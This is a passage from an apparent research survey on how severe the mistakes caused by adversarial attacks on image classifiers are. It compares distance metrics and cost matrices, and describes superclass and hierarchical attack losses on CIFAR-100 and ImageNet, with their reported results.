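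Distance also puts B ahead, but by how much depends on the denominator. Averaged over the successes alone, B's mistakes are about twice as distant as A's. Averaged over all 100 pictures, the two attacks are nearly level, because A's many mild mistakes add up. The two averages are linked by

$$\text{average over all pictures} = \text{success rate} \times \text{average over successes}.$$

The average over successes can fall even as an attack becomes more harmful. Suppose attack B improves, so that the 50 pedestrians it used to fail on are now labeled "cyclist". The attack still causes all its earlier mistakes, plus 50 new ones, yet the average over successes drops from 2.4 to 1.7. The average over all pictures rises from 1.2 to 1.7.

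Averaging distance over mistakes alone can make a bad model look good, because adding mild mistakes lowers the average. Karthik's team found that several published methods for making classifiers' mistakes milder, tested without any attack, had mostly added mild mistakes and left the severe ones in place. For example, Bertinetto's team reported that on the WordNet-based dataset, a method by Barz and Denzler had an average distance of 6.69 per mistake, compared with 6.97 for the ordinary network. But its error rate was 41.5% instead of 31.6%, so the average distance over all pictures rose from 2.20 to 2.78.

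Karthik and colleagues therefore prefer to average the distance over all pictures. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) makes a similar criticism and uses the sum of the distances, which gives the same ranking as the average on a fixed set of pictures.

The all-pictures average may add little to the error count. Bertinetto's team found that it rose and fell almost exactly in line with the error rate. The organisers of the ImageNet competition had stopped using a hierarchical score years earlier because it ranked the entries in the same order as plain error did. An evaluator who wants to know what kind of mistakes an attack causes needs both the average over successes and the success rate.

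### Where meaning and danger part ways

Abreu's team gives the best reason for using distance in meaning as a stand-in for harm. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist will probably still do something sensible, but it may not if it mistakes the pedestrian for a fallen branch. This reasoning works when labels that are close in meaning call for similar actions, which they often don't.

Mushrooms are an exception. ImageNet's classes include hen-of-the-woods, which is edible, and gyromitra, which can kill. Both are fungi, so a taxonomy puts them close together, and a person applying the mug-and-cup rule might well call them related. But for a foraging app, labelling gyromitra as hen-of-the-woods is about the worst mistake possible, while the reverse mistake only leads the user to pass up an edible mushroom.

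"Speed limit 30" and "speed limit 80" are even closer in meaning. They would be neighbours in any sensible taxonomy of road signs, and their embeddings would probably be close too, as the names differ by one number. Yet a car that reads 30 as 80 could drive past a school at a lethal speed. Reading 80 as 70 would rarely hurt anyone, so the harm depends on which signs are confused. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), which studies attacks that put misleading words into pictures, therefore goes too far when it cites the confusion of one road sign with another as a reason to count every misclassification.

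In medicine, the distance between two labels depends on how the taxonomy is organized. A melanoma and a harmless mole both grow from pigment cells, so a taxonomy based on tissue would put them side by side. It would put the mole further from a harmless growth of another cell type, although confusing those two would do the patient little harm. If the taxonomy first split benign from malignant, the melanoma and the mole would be as far apart as possible. But the distance would still be the same in both directions, even though missing a cancer can be fatal and a false alarm usually leads to a biopsy.

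The errors run the other way as well. A cow and a lorry are very different things, but a car should stop for either.

Grouping classes into superclasses by danger level, which Kumano and colleagues leave to future work, would work for the mushrooms. Speed limits would be harder to group this way, because the danger depends on the difference between the true and predicted limits, not on either sign alone.

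### Who sets the costs

Zhang and Evans count harm to whoever deploys the model. This is reasonable for a bank reading cheques, since the bank may lose the money. But when a car hits a pedestrian, the damages the carmaker expects to pay may be much smaller than the harm to the pedestrian. A regulator and a manufacturer could therefore enter very different numbers in the same cell of the cost matrix. If the test is for public safety, the numbers should include harm to everyone affected, and the evaluator should publish them so that others can object.

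Setting penalties by hand also becomes unwieldy as the number of possible mistakes grows. A matrix for 100 classes has 9,900 entries for wrong labels, and one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 999,000. This is partly why Abreu and colleagues turned to semantic similarity.

For a system with a known use, an evaluator can reduce the work by assigning costs to wrong actions instead of wrong labels. If a car responds to its 100 labels in only four ways, such as stopping, slowing, steering around or driving on, there are 12 ways to take one action when another was right. The evaluator sets a cost for each of these, and every pair of labels gets the cost of its pair of actions. If that is still too much work, the evaluator can use a binary matrix, which needs only a yes or no for each entry.

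The costs don't always have to be precise either. In the example of the 100 pedestrians, if the costs of "cyclist" and "car" stay at 1 and 5 and the cost of "road" is *r*, attack A does 120 + 2*r* of harm in total and attack B does 60 + 30*r*. B is worse whenever *r* is above about 2.1, so people who disagree about whether mistaking a pedestrian for road is 10 or 1,000 times as bad as mistaking one for a cyclist would still agree that B is more dangerous.

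## Which wrong labels ordinary untargeted attacks produce

Ordinary untargeted attacks tend to produce wrong labels that resemble the right one. For example, a classifier under attack is much more likely to mislabel a cat as a dog than as a truck. How often the wrong label stays in the true label's category depends on how broad the categories are. About 80% of errors stay in the right category when the labels are divided into two categories, but fewer than 40% do when they are divided into 20.

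### Why the runner-up tends to win

An attacker who uses cross-entropy gains only by lowering the true label's probability, whichever label benefits. The gradient still favours some labels over others. The slope of the loss is $p_j$ for each wrong label's logit and $-(1-p_y)$ for the true label's logit. Because all the probabilities add up to 1, $1-p_y$ is the sum of the wrong labels' probabilities, and the gradient works out as

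$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x (z_j - z_y).$$

Each term raises one wrong label's logit relative to the true label's, with a strength equal to that label's current probability. The cat photograph started with a probability of 0.12 for "dog" and 0.006 for "truck", so the term for "dog" is about 20 times as strong. The imbalance grows as the attack proceeds. If the logits for "dog" and "cat" are both 4 and the logit for "truck" is still −1, the term for "dog" is about 150 times as strong. The attack does not always produce the runner-up label, however, because the logit for "truck" may respond much faster to changes in the picture.

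Hou, Han and Li (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, derive a similar formula and conclude that untargeted attacks in effect target the most similar classes. The runner-up is usually similar to the true class because a network gives a high logit to any class whose template matches the picture, and cats and dogs, for example, have much in common. When Hou, Han and Li ran 20 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 network, it labelled more than 40% of the dogs as cats and more than 40% of the cats as dogs. If the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each would have received about 11%.

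An attack is slightly weaker when it concentrates on a few wrong labels. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) designed a loss that rescales the logits and adds random noise to them so that the attack tries more labels. This loss lowered the accuracy of all 19 networks they tested more than the best of three standard losses did, though the difference was one percentage point or less for 16 of them.

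### Two groups or twenty

Ma and colleagues measured how often a network's wrong label is in the right superclass, both on unaltered pictures and under 20 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255. TRADES, in the table below, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its output when the picture is altered. The last row gives the result for a wrong label picked at random.

| Share of errors that stay in the superclass | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, untouched | CIFAR-100, attacked |
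|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5% | 80.0% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 75.6% | 35.6% | 39.1% |
| TRADES | 77.4% | 77.1% | 34.8% | 38.2% |
| Random wrong label | 47% | 47% | 4% | 4% |

CIFAR-10 has only two superclasses, animals (six classes) and vehicles (four classes), so nearly half of random errors would stay within the true label's superclass. The ordinary network's share of 80% is less than twice that chance rate. On CIFAR-100 the share is 37%, but that is about nine times the chance rate for that dataset.

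On CIFAR-100, the attack strongly favours wrong labels in the correct superclass, but most errors still fall outside it. Each image has 4 wrong labels inside its superclass and 95 outside. In the ordinary network, each of the 4 receives about 9% of the errors on average, and each of the 95 receives about 0.7%. A label inside the superclass is therefore about 14 times as likely as one outside, but there are so many labels outside that together they receive 63% of the errors.

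This may explain why Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, report that few errors cross between superclasses. They trained networks on six datasets to resist attacks and drew a grid for each, showing how often attacks turned each class into every other class. In STL-10, a ten-class dataset much like CIFAR-10, almost no dogs became trucks. The cells for similar classes stand out in such a grid, but with 100 classes, thousands of faint cells can add up to a large total that is easy to miss.

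Ma's team also tested a subset of CIFAR-100 with 25 classes, split equally among five superclasses: fish, vehicles, people, trees and insects. Under attack, about 66% of the ordinary network's errors stayed within the correct superclass, compared with 17% for wrong labels chosen at random. Superclasses in the full dataset also have five classes each, but the subset has only 20 labels outside the correct superclass instead of 95, and none of its superclasses closely resembles another. In the full dataset, by contrast, even labelling a wolf as a fox counts as an error outside the superclass.

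### The share of severe errors and their number

Untargeted attacks cause far more errors both within and between superclasses, although the shares in the table hardly differ between untouched and attacked pictures. Ma and colleagues conclude from those shares that an untargeted attack damages robustness between superclasses no more than no attack does, but this is true only of the average error. In their accuracy results, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network put about 1% of untouched pictures in the wrong superclass and about 20% of attacked ones. On CIFAR-100, the figure rose from 17% to 75%. An untargeted attack on a CIFAR-100 network therefore moves more than half of all the pictures out of their superclass.

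The accuracy figures for CIFAR-100 are also inconsistent with the table. They imply that 25% of the ordinary network's errors stayed in the superclass under attack, whereas the table gives 37%. They also imply that the share was 35% on untouched pictures, so it fell under attack. For the two defended networks, the implied share falls from 27% to 21% and from 25% to 20%. Ma's team does not explain the discrepancy, but the two sets of figures could come from different networks. If the lower figures are right, errors under attack on CIFAR-100 are somewhat more severe than natural ones, as they are on CIFAR-10 for two of the three networks.

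Jeanneret and colleagues measured an adversarially trained network's mistakes more finely, by distance in their evolutionary tree of 1,010 species. The average distance between the wrong label and the right one was 3.25, both on untouched pictures and after 50 steps of PGD. This is close to height 3 in the tree, where species share a biological order. Based on the group sizes the team lists, a wrong species picked at random would be about 5.5 steps away, so the network's mistakes are much milder than random ones with or without an attack.

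Both averages include the 70% of pictures that the network had already mislabelled before the attack, which the team left unaltered. These pictures make up about four-fifths of the errors in the second average, so they could have masked a change, but only a small one. For the two averages to agree to two decimal places, the errors added by the attack must themselves average between about 3.2 and 3.3. In six other networks that the team trained with various budgets and methods, the average mistake changed by at most 0.05 under attack.

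Here too, the number of errors grew while their average severity stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 29.6% to 11.1%, so the average distance over all pictures rose from about 2.3 to 2.9.

### Dogs, devices and other groups in ImageNet

Ozbulak and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They started with 19,025 ImageNet pictures that seven networks all labelled correctly, and attacked them with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's method. This produced 289,244 cases in which an adversarial picture made using one network also fooled another. In 59.6% of these cases, the new label had been among the fooled network's top three for the original picture, and in 71.1% it had been among the top five. The correct label always came first, so the top three include only two wrong labels and the top five only four, and a wrong label chosen at random would be among them 0.2% and 0.4% of the time.

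These figures fit the idea that the runner-up tends to become the wrong label, but they do not test the gradient argument directly, because the attacker steered each picture towards a selected label on the first network and never used the second network's gradients. More likely, a disturbance not designed for a network overturns the smallest leads first. The PGD budget was 38/255, almost five times the usual limit for CIFAR pictures, so the results may differ for fainter changes.

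Ozbulak's team also counted how many of the new labels stayed in the same branch of the ImageNet hierarchy. The chance rates below are for a wrong label picked at random from the other 999.

| Group of the true label | Classes | Errors that stay in the group | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | 522 | 89.3% | 52.2% |
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Devices | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% |
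| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Garments | 24 | 23.4% | 2.3% |
| Motor vehicles | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The 90% for organisms is only about twice the chance rate, and a goldfish labelled as a lion would count towards it. The share for felines is lower, but it is more than 40 times the chance rate. Even so, nearly half of the cat images that fooled a network were labelled as something other than a cat.

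The size of a group only partly explains how often the wrong label falls within it. Canines and devices have almost the same number of classes, yet an attacked image of a canine is labeled as another canine 85% of the time, while the figure for devices is only 34%. This is probably because dogs look alike, whereas devices are grouped by function and need not look alike. For mechanisms, the wrong label falls in the same group hardly more often than chance.

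ImageNet's many dog breeds also make the average error milder. Canines make up 13% of the pictures that Ozbulak's team started with but 18% of the successful attacks, and mild errors are unusually common among them. A dataset with fewer similar classes would probably show a larger share of severe errors.

The study used only pictures that all seven networks classified correctly, so it has no natural errors to compare with the attacked ones. Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022) provide a rough baseline in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* They took 253 ImageNet classes in ten superclasses, such as birds, boats and dogs, and trained one network to name the superclass and another to name the exact class. Without any attack, the first was right 96.5% of the time and the second 71.2%. If the second network confused superclasses about as rarely as the first, nearly nine in ten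 of its wrong labels were in the correct superclass. Wrong labels chosen at random would be in the correct superclass 27% of the time, a high rate because 116 of the classes are dogs.

### Similar in appearance

Networks learn from pictures, so the wrong label an attack produces is a class that looks similar to the true one and is only sometimes related in meaning. Schwinn and colleagues averaged the errors of their CIFAR-10 networks under a strong version of PGD and found that classes mostly swap in pairs. Some pairs are related in meaning, such as cat and dog or car and truck. Others mainly share a background, such as airplane and ship, deer and frog, or deer and bird.

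All of these pairs fall within "animals" or "vehicles", so they count as mild errors when classes are grouped into only those two superclasses. But an airplane may become a ship because both appear against a large expanse of blue, rather than because both are vehicles. Tian and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they changed the background of pictures and the most vulnerable class became more robust.

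In their results for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, attacked sixes often become eights because the shapes are similar. That error could be expensive for a bank that reads cheques, so how similar two digits look can have little to do with how much harm confusing them causes.

With other kinds of data, errors can concentrate in a single class. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) reports this for adversarially trained classifiers on two datasets of hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at each point. Several classes were mistaken mainly for one dominant class. Bare soil, for example, was disproportionately often mistaken for meadow. In ordinary satellite photographs, the errors were spread more evenly. When most errors fall into one class, their severity depends largely on which class it is.

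Counts of this kind are hard to find for newer models. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, studied CLIP, a model that labels a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. They found that versions trained to resist attacks on fine classes did poorly against attacks aimed at superclasses. Such versions may therefore be vulnerable to attackers who want a distant label, but the finding doesn't show how often an ordinary untargeted attack would produce one.

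## Attacks that force a label out of its category

Untargeted attacks move many pictures out of their superclass, and attacks designed to do so can move many more. One adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network still put 43.1% of pictures in the right superclass under an untargeted attack, but only 25.4% under the strongest attack designed to change the superclass. That attack is slow, so later work has mostly looked for faster ones.

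### What counts as success

Kumano and colleagues call a picture $x^*$ a superclass adversarial example of a picture $x$ with true label $y$ if

$$f(x^*) \notin S(y) \quad\text{and}\quad d(x, x^*) \le \epsilon,$$

where $S(y)$ is again the true label's superclass and *d* measures the size of the change.

Ma and colleagues also require that the classifier labelled the original picture correctly. If a classifier already labels a picture of a Persian cat "Siamese cat" and an attacker changes the label to "sedan", the attack succeeds under the looser definition but doesn't count under the stricter one, because the original label was already wrong. The looser definition fits the argument about harm better, since the attacker has turned a trivial mistake into one that could be dangerous.

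### Trying every outside label

The simplest superclass attack is a series of targeted attacks. For a picture from CIFAR-100, Ma's team proceeds as follows.

1. List the 95 fine classes outside the true label's superclass.
2. Take the first of them as the target, start from a random point within the budget, and run targeted PGD.
3. If the classifier now gives the target label, stop and count a success.
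4. Otherwise, go back to the original picture and try the next class on the list.
5. If all 95 targets fail, count the picture as safe.

On a network without adversarial training, untargeted PGD left about 25% of pictures in the right superclass, while the series of targeted attacks, which Ma's team ran on 1,000 test pictures, left none. On an adversarially trained network, untargeted PGD left 37% and the targeted series left 24%. Extra steps do not explain the difference, because the share hardly changed on either network when the team raised the number of untargeted steps from 20 to 200.

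An untargeted test can also rank two models in the wrong order. Under untargeted PGD, a network that Ma's team trained on attacks with random targets outside the right superclass kept 41% of pictures in that superclass, compared with 37% for a network with ordinary adversarial training. Under the series of targeted attacks, the first network kept only 21% and the second kept 24%. The 3-point gap is small for a sample of 1,000 pictures, but the second network was ahead at 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps.

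The drawback is the amount of computation. With 200 steps for each of 95 targets, a picture that resists every attack takes 19,000 gradient computations. ImageNet has nearly 1,000 outside labels for each picture, so such a picture there takes about ten times as many.

Kumano and colleagues made two changes to save time. They sort the outside classes by the logit that each receives on the original picture, and start with the highest, because a targeted attack is more likely to succeed on a label that already scores well. For a picture of a wolf, "fox" would probably come long before "bus". They also let the attacker give up after the first *k* targets. With *k* = 1, the attack is a single targeted attack on the best-scoring outside label. (An attacker could also pick one target for its distance in meaning, as *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*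 does.)

### One attack on the whole group

Another way to save time is to run a single attack with no target, using a loss that covers the whole superclass. The usual losses don't do this. Suppose a superclass contains three cats, and the classifier gives a picture these probabilities:

| Label | Before | After lowering "Persian cat" only |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat (true label) | 0.5 | 0.10 |
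| Siamese cat | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Tabby cat | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Sedan | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The attacker has lowered the probability of "Persian cat" to 0.1, and the difference has been spread over the other labels in proportion to the probabilities they already had. The top label has changed, but it still names a cat. To get "sedan", the attacker has to keep the probabilities of all three cat labels low.

Kumano's team tried 15 losses for this purpose. Most are variants of three formulas, given here in the form based on the margin loss. The attacker tries to maximize each one.

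$$\text{Max:}\quad -\max_{i\in S(y)} z_i + \max_{k\notin S(y)} z_k$$

$$\text{Sum:}\quad -\sum_{i\in S(y)} z_i + \max_{k\notin S(y)} z_k$$

$$\text{LogSumExp:}\quad -\log\sum_{i\in S(y)} e^{z_i} + \max_{k\notin S(y)} z_k$$

All three formulas have the same second term, which raises the highest-scoring label outside the category. Raising several outside labels at once would be wasteful, since the model can predict only one of them. The formulas differ in how they treat the cat labels.

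The max loss lowers only the score of the cat label that currently ranks highest. In the example, it starts with "Persian cat" and switches to "Siamese cat" once that label ranks highest. This takes several steps, and the loss can alternate between the two labels, because lowering one score may raise the other again.

The sum loss pushes all three cat labels down equally hard, so "tabby cat", which was never likely to be the predicted label, is pushed down as hard as "Persian cat".

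LogSumExp is a smooth version of the maximum. Its gradient weights each cat class by that class's share of the group's probability. The three cat classes have a total probability of 0.9, so the weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the Persian, 0.33 for the Siamese and 0.11 for the tabby.

A fourth option keeps the sum but multiplies each logit by its probability, so unlikely cat classes again contribute little. The table shows the superclass accuracy of adversarially trained networks when attacked with each loss. Lower accuracy is better for the attacker.

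| Loss | CIFAR-100, 1 step | CIFAR-100, 100 steps | ImageNet, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.5% | 76.5% | 64.2% |
| Max | 51.8% | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Sum | 57.4% | 35.4% | 29.0% |
| LogSumExp | 51.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| Sum weighted by probability | 55.4% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| Sum of cross-entropies | 73.2% | 72.1% | 37.2% |

The plain sum does clearly worse than the losses that concentrate on the leading cat labels. LogSumExp works best when the attacker can take only one step, and the weighted sum works best over 100 steps. The three best losses differ by only about two or three percentage points at 100 steps, and Kumano's team tested one defended network per dataset, so the ranking of these losses might change on other networks.

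The choice of loss can matter more than the number of steps. On the CIFAR-100 network without adversarial training, one step with LogSumExp left 16.3% of pictures in the right superclass, while a hundred steps of the best ordinary untargeted attack left 26.5%.

The same approach would work for any set $\Omega$ of harmful labels, such as the three that make a car drive on ("open road", "shadow" and "lane marking"). The attacker can maximise

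$$\max_{k\in\Omega} z_k - \max_{i\notin\Omega} z_i,$$

which is positive exactly when the classifier gives one of the three labels. This holds down "cyclist" along with "pedestrian", since neither would make the car drive on. For a superclass attack, the formula is the max loss.

### Why adding up cross-entropies backfires

The last loss in the table looks like the obvious choice. An ordinary untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the true label, so a superclass attack might raise the cross-entropies of all the labels in the superclass:

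$$L = \sum_{i\in S(y)} -\log p_i$$

Yet on CIFAR-100 it barely works at all. The slopes of the loss show why. The slope of a single term $-\log p_i$ with respect to a logit $z_j$ is $p_j$ if *j* and *i* are different labels, and $p_j - 1$ if they are the same. If the superclass has *n* classes, the true label's logit picks up $p_y$ from each of the *n* terms and −1 from its own term, which gives

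$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = n\,p_y - 1.$$

The attacker moves in the direction that increases the loss, so a positive slope means the attack raises the true label's logit. The slope is positive whenever the true label's probability $p_y$ is greater than $1/n$. In CIFAR-100, where $n$ is 5, that threshold is 0.2, and the slope is close to +4 when the classifier is almost certain of the right answer.

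For the picture of the cat, *n* is 3 and the slopes are:

| Label | Probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.5 | 3 × 0.5 − 1 = +0.5 |
| Siamese cat | 0.3 | 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Tabby cat | 0.1 | 3 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.7 |
| Sedan | 0.1 | 3 × 0.1 = +0.3 |

The attack pushes hardest against "tabby cat", which was no obstacle, and raises "Persian cat" more than "sedan". This increases the attack's objective because $-\log p$ grows without limit as the probability of "tabby cat" approaches zero, even if "Persian cat" stays in first place. Kumano and colleagues describe the problem as a conflict between the terms, in which each term lowers its own label and raises all the others, including the other cats.

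When *n* is 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and its slope, $p_y - 1$, is never positive. This probably explains why summing cross-entropies does less badly on ImageNet, where many superclasses contain only one class.

The fault lies in the summing, because cross-entropy can work if the attacker adds up the probabilities first and takes a single logarithm:

$$L = -\log \sum_{i\in S(y)} p_i$$

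This version left 27.1% of pictures in the right superclass on the defended CIFAR-100 network, close to the best result. It did worse than several other losses on the undefended network, where it left 6.6% and they left none. This is probably because its gradients vanish when the classifier is almost certain of the superclass, as they do for ordinary cross-entropy. Kumano's team advises against cross-entropy in any single-run loss, but this seems too sweeping for defended networks.

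Summing the logits before applying softmax works worse. If three cat classes have logits of 4, 3 and 2, their sum is 9, so the classifier appears far more certain of "cats" than it is, and the gradients vanish sooner. On the defended CIFAR-100 network, an attack using this loss left 49.6% of images in the right superclass, doing less damage than an ordinary attack that ignores superclasses.

### Speed and strength compared

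Kumano and colleagues ran all their main tests with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. Every attack, including the untargeted one, continued until the label left the superclass or the steps ran out. The table gives superclass accuracy and running time for the adversarially trained networks. The ImageNet tests used 5,000 pictures.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | Time | ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
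| None | 76.5% | – | 64.2% | – |
| Untargeted | 43.1% | 2 min | 26.1% | 2 min |
| Sorted, first target only | 28.2% | 1 min | 27.5% | 2 min |
| Sorted, first 5 targets | 25.7% | 7 min | 21.9% | 9 min |
| Sorted, all targets | 25.4% | 138 min | 20.6% | about 25 hours |
| All targets in sequence | 25.4% | 170 min | 20.6% | about 34 hours |
| Best single-run loss | 26.3% | 1 min | 21.7% | 2 min |

Sorting the targets on its own saved less than a fifth of the time on CIFAR-100. For about a quarter of the pictures, the attack fails on every target, so the attacker has to try all 95 in any order. Stopping after five targets saves nearly all the time spent on those pictures, and misses only 3 pictures in every 1,000 on CIFAR-100 and 13 in every 1,000 on ImageNet.

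The first target accounts for most of the drop in superclass accuracy that the full search achieves, about 95% on CIFAR-100 and about 84% on ImageNet. A successful attack therefore typically produces a label that already scored well, and such labels tend to resemble the true one. Kumano's team illustrates the attack with a Persian cat that is relabelled as a sedan or a minivan, but the team reports only whether the label left the superclass, so a wolf labelled "fox" would count as much as a wolf labelled "bus".

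On ImageNet, superclass attacks have less of an advantage over the untargeted attack, because the superclasses are so small that almost any wrong label falls outside the correct superclass. Trying only one target did slightly worse than the untargeted attack.

In networks without adversarial training, a targeted attack toward the highest-scoring label outside the correct superclass reduced superclass accuracy from 87.5% to 0% on CIFAR-100 and from 81.7% to 0% on ImageNet. This fits *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, which found that the smallest change that produces a chosen label is only slightly larger than the smallest that produces any wrong label, and that the gap narrows as pictures get larger. A superclass attack is less demanding than forcing one chosen label, because many labels count as success.

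For routine tests, Kumano's team recommends a small *k* or a single-run loss, partly because researchers without large computers could not run the full search. A single-run loss takes a minute or two and comes within about one percentage point of the full search on both datasets. An evaluator who needs a closer estimate can add a few sorted targets.

### Attacks on a taxonomy with several levels

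A superclass attack treats every label outside the category as equally good. Jeanneret and colleagues designed three attacks that instead use the distances in a taxonomy. Each attack has one version for each height *h* in the tree and changes which labels enter the cross-entropy loss.

The first two attacks use the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j\in J} e^{z_j}},$$

where *J* is a set of labels that always includes the true one. For the lower hierarchical attack, LHA@*h*, the set contains the labels at distance *h* or less. For the greater hierarchical attack, GHA@*h*, it contains the true label and those at distance *h* or more. GHA@1 leaves nothing out, so it is ordinary PGD.

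The node-based hierarchical attack, NHA@*h*, works on categories. It gives each category *c* at height *h* the highest logit of any label inside it, $m_c = \max_{i\in c} z_i$, and then attacks the category $c_y$ that contains the true label:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{m_{c_y}}}{\sum_c e^{m_c}}$$

In a small taxonomy, "Siamese cat" is at distance 1 from "Persian cat", "beagle" at 2 and "minivan" at 3. For a picture of a Persian cat, LHA@1 compares the score for "Persian cat" with the score for "Siamese cat" alone. GHA@2 compares it with the scores for "beagle" and "minivan", but not "Siamese cat". NHA@2 compares the score of the best-scoring animal with the scores of everything that is not an animal.

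GHA has the same weakness as an ordinary loss in the three-cat example. It lowers the score for "Persian cat" without keeping the score for "Siamese cat" down, so "Siamese cat" may become the top label. NHA avoids this, as the max loss does, by lowering the score of whichever animal label is currently highest.

Jeanneret's team tested the attacks on its tree of 1,010 species, using 50 iterations of PGD. Among pictures whose label changed, the average mistake under NHA was between 0.86 and 1.67 steps more distant than under ordinary PGD, depending on the height, but NHA changed fewer labels. The table gives results for a network adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255, which labelled 31.4% of untouched pictures correctly. The last two columns follow from the team's reported accuracies and average mistakes, because it attacked only pictures that the network had labelled correctly.

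| Attack | Still labelled correctly | Average distance of the new mistakes | Distance added per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 12.3% | 3.2 | 60 |
| LHA@1 | 14.6% | 2.0 | 34 |
| GHA@3 | 15.1% | 3.8 | 63 |
| GHA@6 | 18.4% | 4.0 | 51 |
| NHA@1 | 15.1% | 4.1 | 67 |
| NHA@3 | 16.4% | 4.3 | 65 |
| NHA@4 | 20.6% | 4.5 | 49 |
| NHA@6 | 23.1% | 4.6 | 38 |

Node-based attacks at low heights do the most harm by total distance. NHA@1 changes fewer labels than PGD but adds about 10% more distance overall. From height 4 upwards, the attack fails so often that its total distance falls below PGD's, even though each success is more severe.

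The sharpest drop comes between heights 3 and 4. The tree's categories are 34 biological orders at height 3 and only nine biological classes at height 4. An attacker can move a bird out of its order by getting it labeled as a bird from another order, but moving it out of its class requires a label for something other than a bird.

The low heights may not be best for every attacker. If only the most distant mistakes did harm, total distance would be the wrong measure, and an attack at a greater height might do more damage with fewer successes.

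At heights 5 and 6, LHA changed slightly more labels than ordinary PGD, even though it ignores the most distant labels. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that some labels contribute gradients that don't help the attacker. The difference was less than a tenth of a percentage point, so it has little practical importance.

### Mistakes that an attacker can make worse

Jeanneret's team also built a hierarchical version of AutoAttack by adding NHA@3 to the attacks it already contains. The team attacked every picture that the network had placed in the right taxonomic order, even if the species was already wrong, and this second change probably mattered more.

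| Budget | Attack | Accuracy | Average mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | NHA@3 | 16.4% | 3.41 |
| 4/255 | Hierarchical AutoAttack | 16.7% | 4.32 |
| 8/255 | NHA@3 | 5.7% | 3.87 |
| 8/255 | Hierarchical AutoAttack | 5.0% | 4.92 |

The accuracies are nearly the same, but the average mistake is about one step more distant. Most of that increase probably comes from pictures that already had a wrong but closely related label. Ordinary tests don't attack mislabelled pictures, which make up more than two-thirds of this dataset. At 8/255, the average mistake under hierarchical AutoAttack is not far below the 5.5 steps expected from a species picked at random.

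### Edited pictures and two-stage classifiers

All the attacks so far keep every change within a small budget. Shahin Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, used a different limit. Their attack, FilterFool, trains a small network to alter a picture so that the result looks like the output of an ordinary photo filter, for example one that brightens the picture or sharpens its details. To push the label out of its group, the attacker minimises

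$$L = \sum_{i\in S(y)} \max(0, z_i) - \max_{k\notin S(y)} z_k.$$

This is the sum loss with the sign reversed and one improvement. Any negative logit in the group counts as zero, so lowering it further does not change the loss.

The team sorted ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds, devices and vehicles, and attacked 3,000 pictures. FilterFool moved nearly all the pictures out of their group on the network it was attacking. Six untargeted attacks each moved between 36% and 41%. An iterated attack aimed at the least likely label moved 97%, almost as many as FilterFool.

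FilterFool had a clearer advantage further down the list of labels. In one comparison, it removed every label in the group from the classifier's top ten for 95% of pictures, while the attack that aims for the least likely label did so for 58%. A photo search tool that stores several labels per picture would still find many of the pictures changed by the least-likely-label attack.

The comparison with the other attacks is not entirely even, because FilterFool changes pictures more than attacks with a small budget do. When 33 people compared its pictures with normally filtered ones, they saw no difference 83% of the time. The pictures therefore pass for filtered photographs, but a filtered photograph can look quite different from the original.

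Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also point out that the groups can be based on something other than similarity. For instance, a dataset of 365 scene types divides into 60 private and 305 non-private types. Someone who wants to stop software from recognising private photographs could use the same loss with those two groups.

Some classifiers make the attacker's task easier by choosing the category first. Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues built one for 393 ImageNet classes in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025). Its first network picks one of eight categories, such as fish, food or vehicle, and a specialised second network then picks the fine class. An attacker can use an ordinary untargeted attack on the first network, because any change to that network's label changes the category. The first network was right on 96% of untouched pictures, but versions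 of PGD and DeepFool changed the category of every picture in the test.

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much more an image must change for its label to leave the category. For the first network, the smallest change DeepFool found that moved the label out of its category was a little over twice as large, by L2 norm, as the one that altered only the fine class. Both were below half a percent of the size of the picture.

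In one of their examples, an attack changed "vehicle" to "clothes" by shifting the network's attention from a car to the person sitting inside it. Two labels can be far apart in a taxonomy and still be easy to confuse if both things appear in the same photograph.

### Models the attacker cannot inspect

The near-perfect success rates above all come from white-box attacks. FilterFool did much worse when the team made pictures on one network and tested them on another. Two other networks put between 8% and 29% of the pictures made on ResNet50 outside their original group, depending on the filter and the network. They gave many more a wrong fine label, so a change of category transfers less well than a change of label.

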